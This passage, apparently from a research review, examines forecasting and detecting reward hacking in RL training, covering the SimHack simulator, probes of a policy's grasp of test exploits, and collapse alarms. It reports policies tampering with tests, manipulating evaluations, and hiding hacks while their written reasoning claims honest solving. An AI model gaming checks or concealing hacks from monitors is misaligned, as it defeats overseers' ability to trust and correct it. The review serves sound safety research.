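| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

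Each detector fell below 60% on at least one task. A developer would need to know which agents were bad to choose the best detector for each task. The samples are also small. The COVID task has 42 pairs of a bad and an acceptable agent, so one pair changes the score by 2.4 percentage points.

The researchers also report the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of bad agents caught. On the first task, all three detectors had a best F1 score of 0.824. A detector that flagged all ten agents would have scored the same, because seven of them were bad.

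This kind of detector examines agents after they finish training, so even a perfect one would give no early warning. A developer could still use it to avoid deploying a bad agent.

### Why the language-model curves look smoother

Pan and colleagues' results are consistent with the smooth curves of Gao and colleagues because the two experiments varied different things. Pan and colleagues mainly compared finished agents of different sizes, while Gao and colleagues followed a policy of fixed size as it moved away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues also compared two policy sizes and saw no sudden change, but two sizes are too few to rule one out. Whether an experiment varies agent size or training time can matter even within one environment. In the Atari game, longer training on a proxy that penalized jerky movement too lightly eventually lowered true reward, but increasing agent size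 with the same kind of proxy did not.

The rewards differed too. A hand-written reward that omits something important can have one large loophole, which an agent either finds or doesn't. A learned reward model is more likely to have many small errors that affect different prompts, though it can also have a large loophole.

Averaging gold reward over prompts can hide sudden drops on individual prompts. Suppose the gold reward for each prompt drops by 1 at a single distance, and these distances are spread evenly between d = 2 and d = 6. The average then declines steadily over that range, by 0.25 per unit of distance.

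Best-of-n smooths the curve further. Suppose every answer in the top fraction δ of the proxy ranking is worthless and all the others are equally good. With n draws, the share of the total fall that has occurred is 1 − (1 − δ)^n. This share rises from 10% to 90% as n grows by a factor of about 22, which corresponds to about 3.1 nats, so even a sharp boundary between good and worthless answers produces a gradual decline. Reinforcement learning lacks this built-in smoothing because each update changes which answers the policy will produce next.

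A trick that works on most prompts could therefore cause a sudden change in a language model too. The rubric experiments by Wang and colleagues give some evidence of this. None of their runs began hacking in the first 60 steps, but six did later, at steps ranging from 68 to 478. In five of the six, use of the rewarded quirk then grew by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was a run that rewarded a strict output format, which the policy could produce on request only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other quirks. Wang and colleagues, however, describe hacking as emerging gradually.

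A different early measurement did give some indication of when hacking would start. For the first 60 steps of each run, Wang and colleagues divided the odds that a successful answer showed the quirk by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. This ratio was below 0.6 in the two runs where hacking started latest and above 0.9 in the three where it started earliest. Training that rewards good answers also reinforces whatever tends to accompany them, which may be how the policy finds the quirk. But the pattern comes from only six runs, and a developer would have to know which quirk to look for.

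When hacking recedes during training, its low rate is a poor guide to what follows. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes runs in which hacking recedes while the policy solves problems legitimately, then returns and becomes the dominant strategy. The researchers limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, lowering the limit in steps from 50 to 10, and hacking returned sooner at lower limits. With easier problems, hacking never returned in one of two language models. The supply of legitimate reward may therefore be a better guide than the rate of hacking. Deng and colleagues likewise warn that in programming tasks, a policy that rarely hacks at first may discover an exploit and rapidly amplify it.

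### Policies that manipulate their evaluation

All these failures can happen without deliberate deception by the policy. Gao and colleagues, whose policies were too weak to manipulate the reward model on purpose, warn that stronger policies may do so, possibly causing abrupt changes. Fitting the curves more precisely wouldn't help predict such changes, because a strategy that becomes possible only above some level of ability doesn't affect measurements taken below it.

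*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) offers an economic account of how this might happen. An agent divides its effort between doing the task and manipulating the evaluation. While the agent is weak, it gains little from manipulation, so greater ability leads to better work. Beyond some level of ability, it gains more from manipulation and shifts its effort there, even though its goal hasn't changed. If the shift is sharp enough, a more capable agent produces worse results than a less capable one. The paper presents this as a conjecture that depends on another conjecture. If it is right, results would improve as ability increases until just before the reversal, so a developer extrapolating from them would forecast further improvement.

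## Forecasting the onset of reward hacking in training on code

Developers who train a policy to write programs often replace the learned reward model with automatic tests. A program that passes the tests earns the reward, regardless of what a person or a reward model would prefer. Tests don't have a reward model's many small errors in judging quality, but they can have loopholes that let a program pass without doing the task.

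When training against tests fails, a growing share of answers use the same exploit, whereas under a reward model many answers get slightly worse. The exploit usually earns as much reward as a correct solution, so training reinforces it as soon as the policy finds it. Researchers therefore track the share of answers that are hacks and try to forecast the onset of hacking, which Deng and colleagues place at the point where half of all answers are hacks.

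The onset of hacking can come before or after the peak in gold reward. Suppose a policy solves 30% of its problems and fails the rest. If it learns to hack 50% of the problems, all of which it used to fail, its gold pass rate stays at 30%. If the hacks replace correct solutions instead, the gold pass rate starts to fall with the first few hacks.

Developers can try to close the loopholes, but Deng and colleagues note that this gets harder as training environments become more complex. They cite Anthropic's August 2026 account, which said that hacks and loopholes had begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them. Developers can also penalize answers that a monitor flags, but the policy may then learn to hide its hacks. With a forecast, developers could instead choose a training recipe under which hacking takes over late or not at all.

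### The initial hacking rate is a weak predictor

The simplest forecast uses the rate at which the policy hacks before training starts. Deng and colleagues credit Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) with showing that this rate helps predict the onset, although the course of training matters too. In their own runs, a policy with a higher initial rate could take much longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate.

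This may be because a moderate difference in how fast hacking grows can outweigh a tenfold difference in its starting rate. Suppose training multiplies the odds of a hack by the same factor at every step. To reach a rate of 50%, the odds must grow 99-fold for a policy that starts at 1% and 999-fold for one that starts at 0.1%. The second policy takes only about 50% longer, because the time is proportional to the logarithm of that growth, while halving the speed of growth doubles the time.

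Very low rates are also hard to measure. If one answer in a million is a hack, a developer who samples 10,000 answers has a 1% chance of seeing one. Importance sampling may get round this. The developer samples from a second model that hacks often, and weights each hack by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the second model.

EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* project aimed to find out whether such estimates are accurate, and whether changes in them show which problems a policy is likely to end up hacking. With reliable estimates, a developer could sometimes conclude that hacks are too rare for any to appear in a planned run. But many different texts count as hacks, so a second model that produces only a few kinds will usually make the estimate too low.

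The rate also depends on the prompt and the model family. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless they were prompted to look for hacks. After training on examples of hacking, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized to hacking other coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

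### How SimHack simulates a training run

Deng and colleagues' simulator, SimHack, uses the initial rate only as a starting point and then simulates the rest of the run. For each training problem, it tracks only the probabilities that the policy's next answer is correct, a hack, or anything else, without modeling the policy's parameters.

The real runs used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that draws several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. SimHack imitates this as follows:

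1. Estimate the three starting probabilities for every problem from answers by the untrained policy. The main experiments used 1,024 answers per problem.
2. Take the problems that the recipe schedules for the current step, and draw simulated answers to each from its current probabilities.
3. Give each simulated answer its reward, subtract the group's average and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
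4. Combine the advantages into a signal that can affect every problem. Each problem has fitted numbers for how strongly its correct answers and hacks influence other problems, and for how strongly it responds to them.
5. Use the signal to update the log-odds of a correct answer and of a hack on every problem, turn these back into probabilities, and return to step 2.

For the update, let Δ be the total change in one of these log-odds since training began. The signal determines two numbers, A and b, and the simulator calculates

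g = A·Δ + b

M_new = β·M + (1 − β)·g

Δ_new = Δ + ρ·M_new

A strengthens or weakens the changes that training has already made, and b adds new ones. M is a running average that smooths the updates, β sets how much of the old average to keep, and ρ follows the recipe's learning rate.

Because the simulator works with log-odds, it can produce a hacking rate that stays low for a long time and then rises quickly. Suppose the policy starts with 20% correct answers, 1% hacks and 79% other answers on some problem. If Δ for hacks rises to 2 while Δ for correct answers stays at zero, the hacking rate is only 7%. At 4 it is 36%, and at 6 it is 80%.

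Deng and colleagues fit the simulator by choosing the parameters that make the behaviour recorded at each step of real reference runs most probable. They can then simulate a new recipe 100 times on an ordinary processor, and the 100 onsets form the forecast distribution.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers collected 325 real runs using two Qwen3 models, one with 0.6 billion parameters and one with 4 billion. The runs covered 33 recipes and two kinds of loophole. One loophole let a program influence the tests that judged it, and the other gave full reward for handling only the examples shown in the prompt.

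For the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten runs of the small model, all with one recipe and the first kind of loophole. They then forecast the onset for eight recipes with the larger model, without using any of its runs for fitting. Each recipe had ten real runs. As a comparison, they used five of each recipe's runs to forecast the other five, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The table gives the error in the median onset.

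| Recipe for the 4-billion-parameter model | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Problems most often hacked come first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Problems most often hacked come last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 answers per problem instead of 16 | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 answers per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
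| Lower learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

SimHack also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between forecast and real onsets, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs.

The two zeros probably reflect how the paper handles runs that never reach onset rather than accurate forecasting. It records the last step of such a run as the onset, so a recipe under which hacking never takes over automatically gets an error of zero. Without that recipe, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%.

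The simulator, though fitted to a smaller model, forecasts onset more accurately than five real runs of the recipe because onset varies a lot between runs, which makes the median of five a noisy estimate. The 23.5% is the typical gap between the medians of two halves of the same ten runs. A forecast midway between the two medians would miss each by about 12%, so SimHack's error is about as small as this test could show. A larger number of real runs might forecast onset as well as SimHack does.

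A cautious developer would want to know a training step that 80% of runs reach before reward hacking begins, and SimHack had almost no advantage in forecasting it. Its average loss was 7.9%, against 8.3% for the five real runs. This loss counts a forecast that is too late four times as heavily as one that is too early, so 7.9% could mean a forecast 10% too late or 39% too early.

SimHack's saving in computation is clearer. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, while one run of the larger model took about 49. Five real runs of the larger model for each of the eight recipes would therefore take nearly 2,000 GPU-hours. SimHack also requires sampling the starting policy, but only once for all recipes that share it.

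### Choosing the order of training problems

Deng and colleagues designed several orders of the same training problems by hand to delay hacking, picked the four that looked best in simulation, and trained real policies with them. On average, hacking began 96.6% later than under four ordinary orders. Before onset, the share of problems solved without hacking was also 4.7% higher in relative terms.

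Real onsets were generally later for orders with later simulated onsets, with a rank correlation of 0.79 across the eight orders. The paper compares the designers' chosen orders with ordinary ones instead of with the designs that the simulator rejected. Because the designers were already trying to delay hacking, this comparison doesn't show how much of the delay is due to SimHack.

Putting easy problems first, a common practice, led to earlier reward hacking than many of the alternatives did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves many hard problems for late in training, when there are few correct answers to compete with hacks. In GRPO, for example, a single hack among 16 answers has an advantage of 3.9 if the other 15 fail, but 0.9 if eight of them are correct and earn the same reward.

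Sampling more answers per problem can also make reward hacking start earlier, because the policy is more likely to come across a rare hack. If 0.1% of answers are hacks, a group of 16 answers contains at least one hack 1.6% of the time, and a group of 64 contains at least one 6.2% of the time.

These forecasts depend on knowing the loophole in advance. To fit SimHack, the reference runs have to contain the hack, and a detector has to label it. The detector in these experiments used complete test suites, so fitting the simulator required gold measurements. If a larger model finds an exploit that the small one never used, as in the sudden transitions that Pan and colleagues observed, SimHack has no data on it. The new recipe also has to use the same pool of problems, because the fitted values are specific to individual problems.

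The forecast is about hacking, which isn't quite the same as a fall in quality. Some programs solve the problem but also interfere with the tests, and the detector counts these as hacks. Half of a policy's answers could therefore be hacks before the gold pass rate has fallen much.

### Questioning the policy during training

Beigi and colleagues look for a warning inside the run itself. The diagnostics described earlier examined a reward model's internal representation, but theirs examines what the policy has learned about its own tests. They measure three abilities:

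- judging whether a program really solves the task
- predicting whether the proxy tests will accept it
- explaining how a program could pass those tests without solving the task

In their main experiments, the researchers trained a programming model with 14 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they showed it a fixed set of programs without test results and asked it one question for each ability. Two other language models graded its replies from 0 to 5, and human annotators agreed with the grades on 92% of the examples they checked. The three abilities passed a common threshold in order, at about steps 27, 47 and 103.

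The warning signal is the share of programs on which the policy gets a grade of at least 4 for each of the three abilities, counting only programs that pass at least 80% of the proxy tests and less than 10% of the gold tests. This share passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began near step 164. The researchers define sustained hacking as a hacking rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations.

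A developer can already measure the hacking rate in this setup, so the probe is useful only if it adds information beyond that rate. Beigi and colleagues sorted 200 pre-onset checkpoints by their current hacking rate and probe score, then looked at the hacking rate 20 steps later.

| Current hacking rate | Low probe score | Medium probe score | High probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
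| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A policy that hardly ever hacked but had a high probe score went on to hack more than one that hacked often but had a low score. This is good evidence that the probe measures something the hacking rate doesn't. However, the probe score rises during training, so the high-scoring checkpoints in each row may simply come from later in the run. The table doesn't show whether the probe predicts later hacking better than the step number would.

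### The probe's warning came after the gold peak

The gold pass rate peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the proxy pass rate climbed to 86%. The probe passed its threshold about 24 steps after the gold peak. It warned of sustained hacking, but too late for a developer to stop training at the best policy.

Gold performance could fall this early because not every bad program counts as a hack. Beigi and colleagues tracked programs that passed the proxy tests but only some of the gold tests, and these became more common before outright hacking took over. Some hacking also occurred between steps 100 and 164, but too rarely to count as sustained.

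The first two abilities passed their thresholds before the gold pass rate peaked. But an alarm based on them would probably go off in healthy runs too, because a policy that gets better at programming without hacking should also get better at recognizing correct programs and predicting test results. The third ability is more specific to hacking, but it passed its threshold at step 103, around the time of the peak.

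One experiment shows that the combined score can give a false alarm. At about step 180, the researchers switched a hacking policy to the gold reward. Its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the probe score stayed at about 0.73, far above the threshold. When they later restored the flawed tests, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The probe therefore measures the policy's ability to hack, while whether it hacks depends on the current reward.

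In another experiment, the researchers closed two of the three loopholes. The policy then hacked through the remaining one, and its ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit did. A developer who had closed some loopholes could use this to predict which one the policy would exploit next, provided the probe covered that exploit.

That condition applies to the whole method, because the fixed programs include examples of the hacks. The 0.35 threshold is also descriptive. Beigi and colleagues say nearby thresholds give the same ordering, but they don't report a false-alarm rate over separate healthy runs.

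The policy's internal activations gave slightly earlier signals, at about steps 22, 43 and 96. To find them, the researchers compared activations for high-graded and low-graded replies at step 200, after hacking had become common. A developer couldn't make this comparison soon enough to get early warning in the same run and would need to reuse the result from an earlier one.

### Warnings from written reasoning

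Reading the reasoning that the policy writes before its answer would be simpler than asking it direct questions. Beigi and colleagues had the same two language models grade this reasoning for the three abilities, but it revealed less than the direct questions did. About a third of the cases in which the policy could explain an exploit when asked didn't show up in its written reasoning.

Training can widen this gap. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that one training run had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

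Similarly, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, some runs with a penalty produced models that hacked while their reasoning described solving the task. An alarm that counts mentions of hacking could therefore fail to go off as hacking spreads. Direct questions don't rely on what the policy mentions unprompted, but Beigi and colleagues didn't test them on a policy trained to hide its hacks.

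### Training collapse is a different failure

Some simpler signals warn of training collapse, in which the policy can no longer do its task. Unlike overoptimization, collapse normally lowers the training reward too. A warning of collapse can save computation or preserve a good policy, but it doesn't reveal failures that the training reward misses.

*LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a clear example of training failure without reward hacking in a coding agent, a policy that runs commands and edits files. Over 29 steps, the training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 and the reward on held-out tasks fell from 0.230 to 0.014. Since neither reward rose, the agent was not hacking the reward. Late in the run, it wrote commands into its replies as ordinary text without running them.

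The paper suggests monitoring the agreement between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the policy. This agreement dropped below 0.95 at step 21, eight steps before the researchers stopped the run. But the paper also places the collapse more than ten steps before some setup failures that began at step 17. The collapse therefore started before step 7, well before the agreement dropped.

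### A rule tested on held-out collapses

Wang (2026) presents the best-tested alarm for collapse in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. Wang trained agents to play a text-based household game, rewarding them for completing tasks and adding a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. The agents learned to stay where nothing surprising happened, so their predictions became perfect, but they stopped completing tasks.

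A small bonus can do this because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. If every attempt in the group fails, the rewards differ mainly by the bonus λ·s, where λ is its size and s is the agent's prediction score. The advantage is then approximately

(λ·s − λ·average of s) / (λ·standard deviation of s) = (s − average of s) / standard deviation of s

The λ cancels, so making the bonus smaller doesn't weaken its effect. Wang reduced it tenfold, and training still collapsed. When Wang removed the division by the standard deviation, the agents did as well as those trained without the bonus.

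This case resembles reward hacking in that the agents maximized one part of the reward at the expense of the task. But the bonus was worth at most 0.1 over a whole game and completing the task was worth 10, so the total reward collapsed as well.

Wang's rule raises an alarm when the policy's choices have become less varied, its predictions are at least 95% accurate, and its games last at least 95% of the maximum length. Wang set these thresholds using four collapsed runs, then applied the rule unchanged to fourteen others. It flagged all three collapses, 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, and one of the eleven runs that did not collapse. That last alarm may not have been false, because the run later turned out to perform below the baseline.

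This is a proper test of an alarm, but a small one, with only three collapses. A rule that catches half of all collapses would catch all three one time in eight. Two of the healthy runs had influenced the design of the rule, and Wang never applied it to several collapses that happened later. The lead times are measured to the point where success has almost vanished, which can be long after it starts to fall. In one of the runs used to set the thresholds, success began to decline around step 45 and reached zero at step 85.

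A warning can help rescue these runs only if it arrives before the decline sets in, because collapsed agents didn't recover. Another 120 steps of training didn't help one of them, and neither did phasing out the bonus or removing the division by the standard deviation after the collapse. Phasing out the bonus early, while the agent was still improving, did prevent a collapse.

### Simple signals can point in opposite directions

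Wang's rule combines three measurements because one alone was unreliable. Entropy, which measures how varied a policy's choices are, fell before the collapses, but it also fell in healthy runs. In one healthy run, it fell to 0.04 just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%.

In other runs, the warning sign was a rise in entropy. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) trained small language models on the same household game, a shopping task and a search task. Entropy tended to surge late in training, after the reward had stopped improving. In the shopping task, one model's reward dropped abruptly after the surge, but elsewhere the reward sometimes only levelled off. A developer needs to know which kind of failure to expect before treating a rise or a fall in entropy as an alarm.

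The number of turns an agent takes has the same problem. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports that a search agent's turn count became erratic about 15 steps before its reward fell. Verma recommends saving the policy and intervening when the count exceeds 1.5 times its usual level. In *LEGO-RL*, by contrast, a fall in the average turn count towards one was the sign of collapse.

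Verma calls the 1.5 a rule of thumb. The pattern comes from four failed runs of one agent, so it can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. The book's summary lists different problems for the four runs, including a crash and a lack of learning, and doesn't give the timing of the spike and fall in each. An agent might also take more turns because it has learned to search more thoroughly.

### A signal that failed on new runs

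A promising signal can fail completely on new runs. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, studied a model that learned to predict the physics and rewards of a simulated lunar lander. A planner used these predictions to search for the best actions. As training continued, the model's predictions on recorded flights kept improving, but in some runs the planner's real score rose and then collapsed.

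This resembles overoptimization, except that the measure that kept improving was accuracy on recorded data instead of a proxy reward.

The first version of the paper proposed a warning signal based on how much of the predicted reward depends on things the lander can observe. In the one run it analysed, the signal had a correlation of −0.71 with the planner's score. When the researchers analysed more runs, the correlation ranged from −0.71 to 0.79, and they withdrew the claim.

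They also tested the signal as an alarm by fixing a threshold on 19 runs and applying it to 12 new ones. It produced two hits, one false alarm and six misses. When the signal changed direction during training, it usually did so after the planner's score had turned.

Smolyanskiy and Shock then searched for a better signal among 108 candidates, all calculated from the model and recorded data. None was statistically significant after correcting for the number of candidates. The best had a correlation of 0.82 with the outcome in the original 17 runs, but only −0.17 and −0.09 in two checks on 12 new runs. With so many candidates and so few runs, a correlation as high as 0.82 can easily arise by chance.

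With the same random seed and configuration, a run collapsed on one type of graphics card but stayed healthy on another. One run of a recipe is therefore weak evidence of how the next will go, which is also why Deng and colleagues forecast a distribution of onsets. Smolyanskiy and Shock recommend regularly testing the planner in the environment itself, on a small budget, instead of relying on measurements from recorded data.
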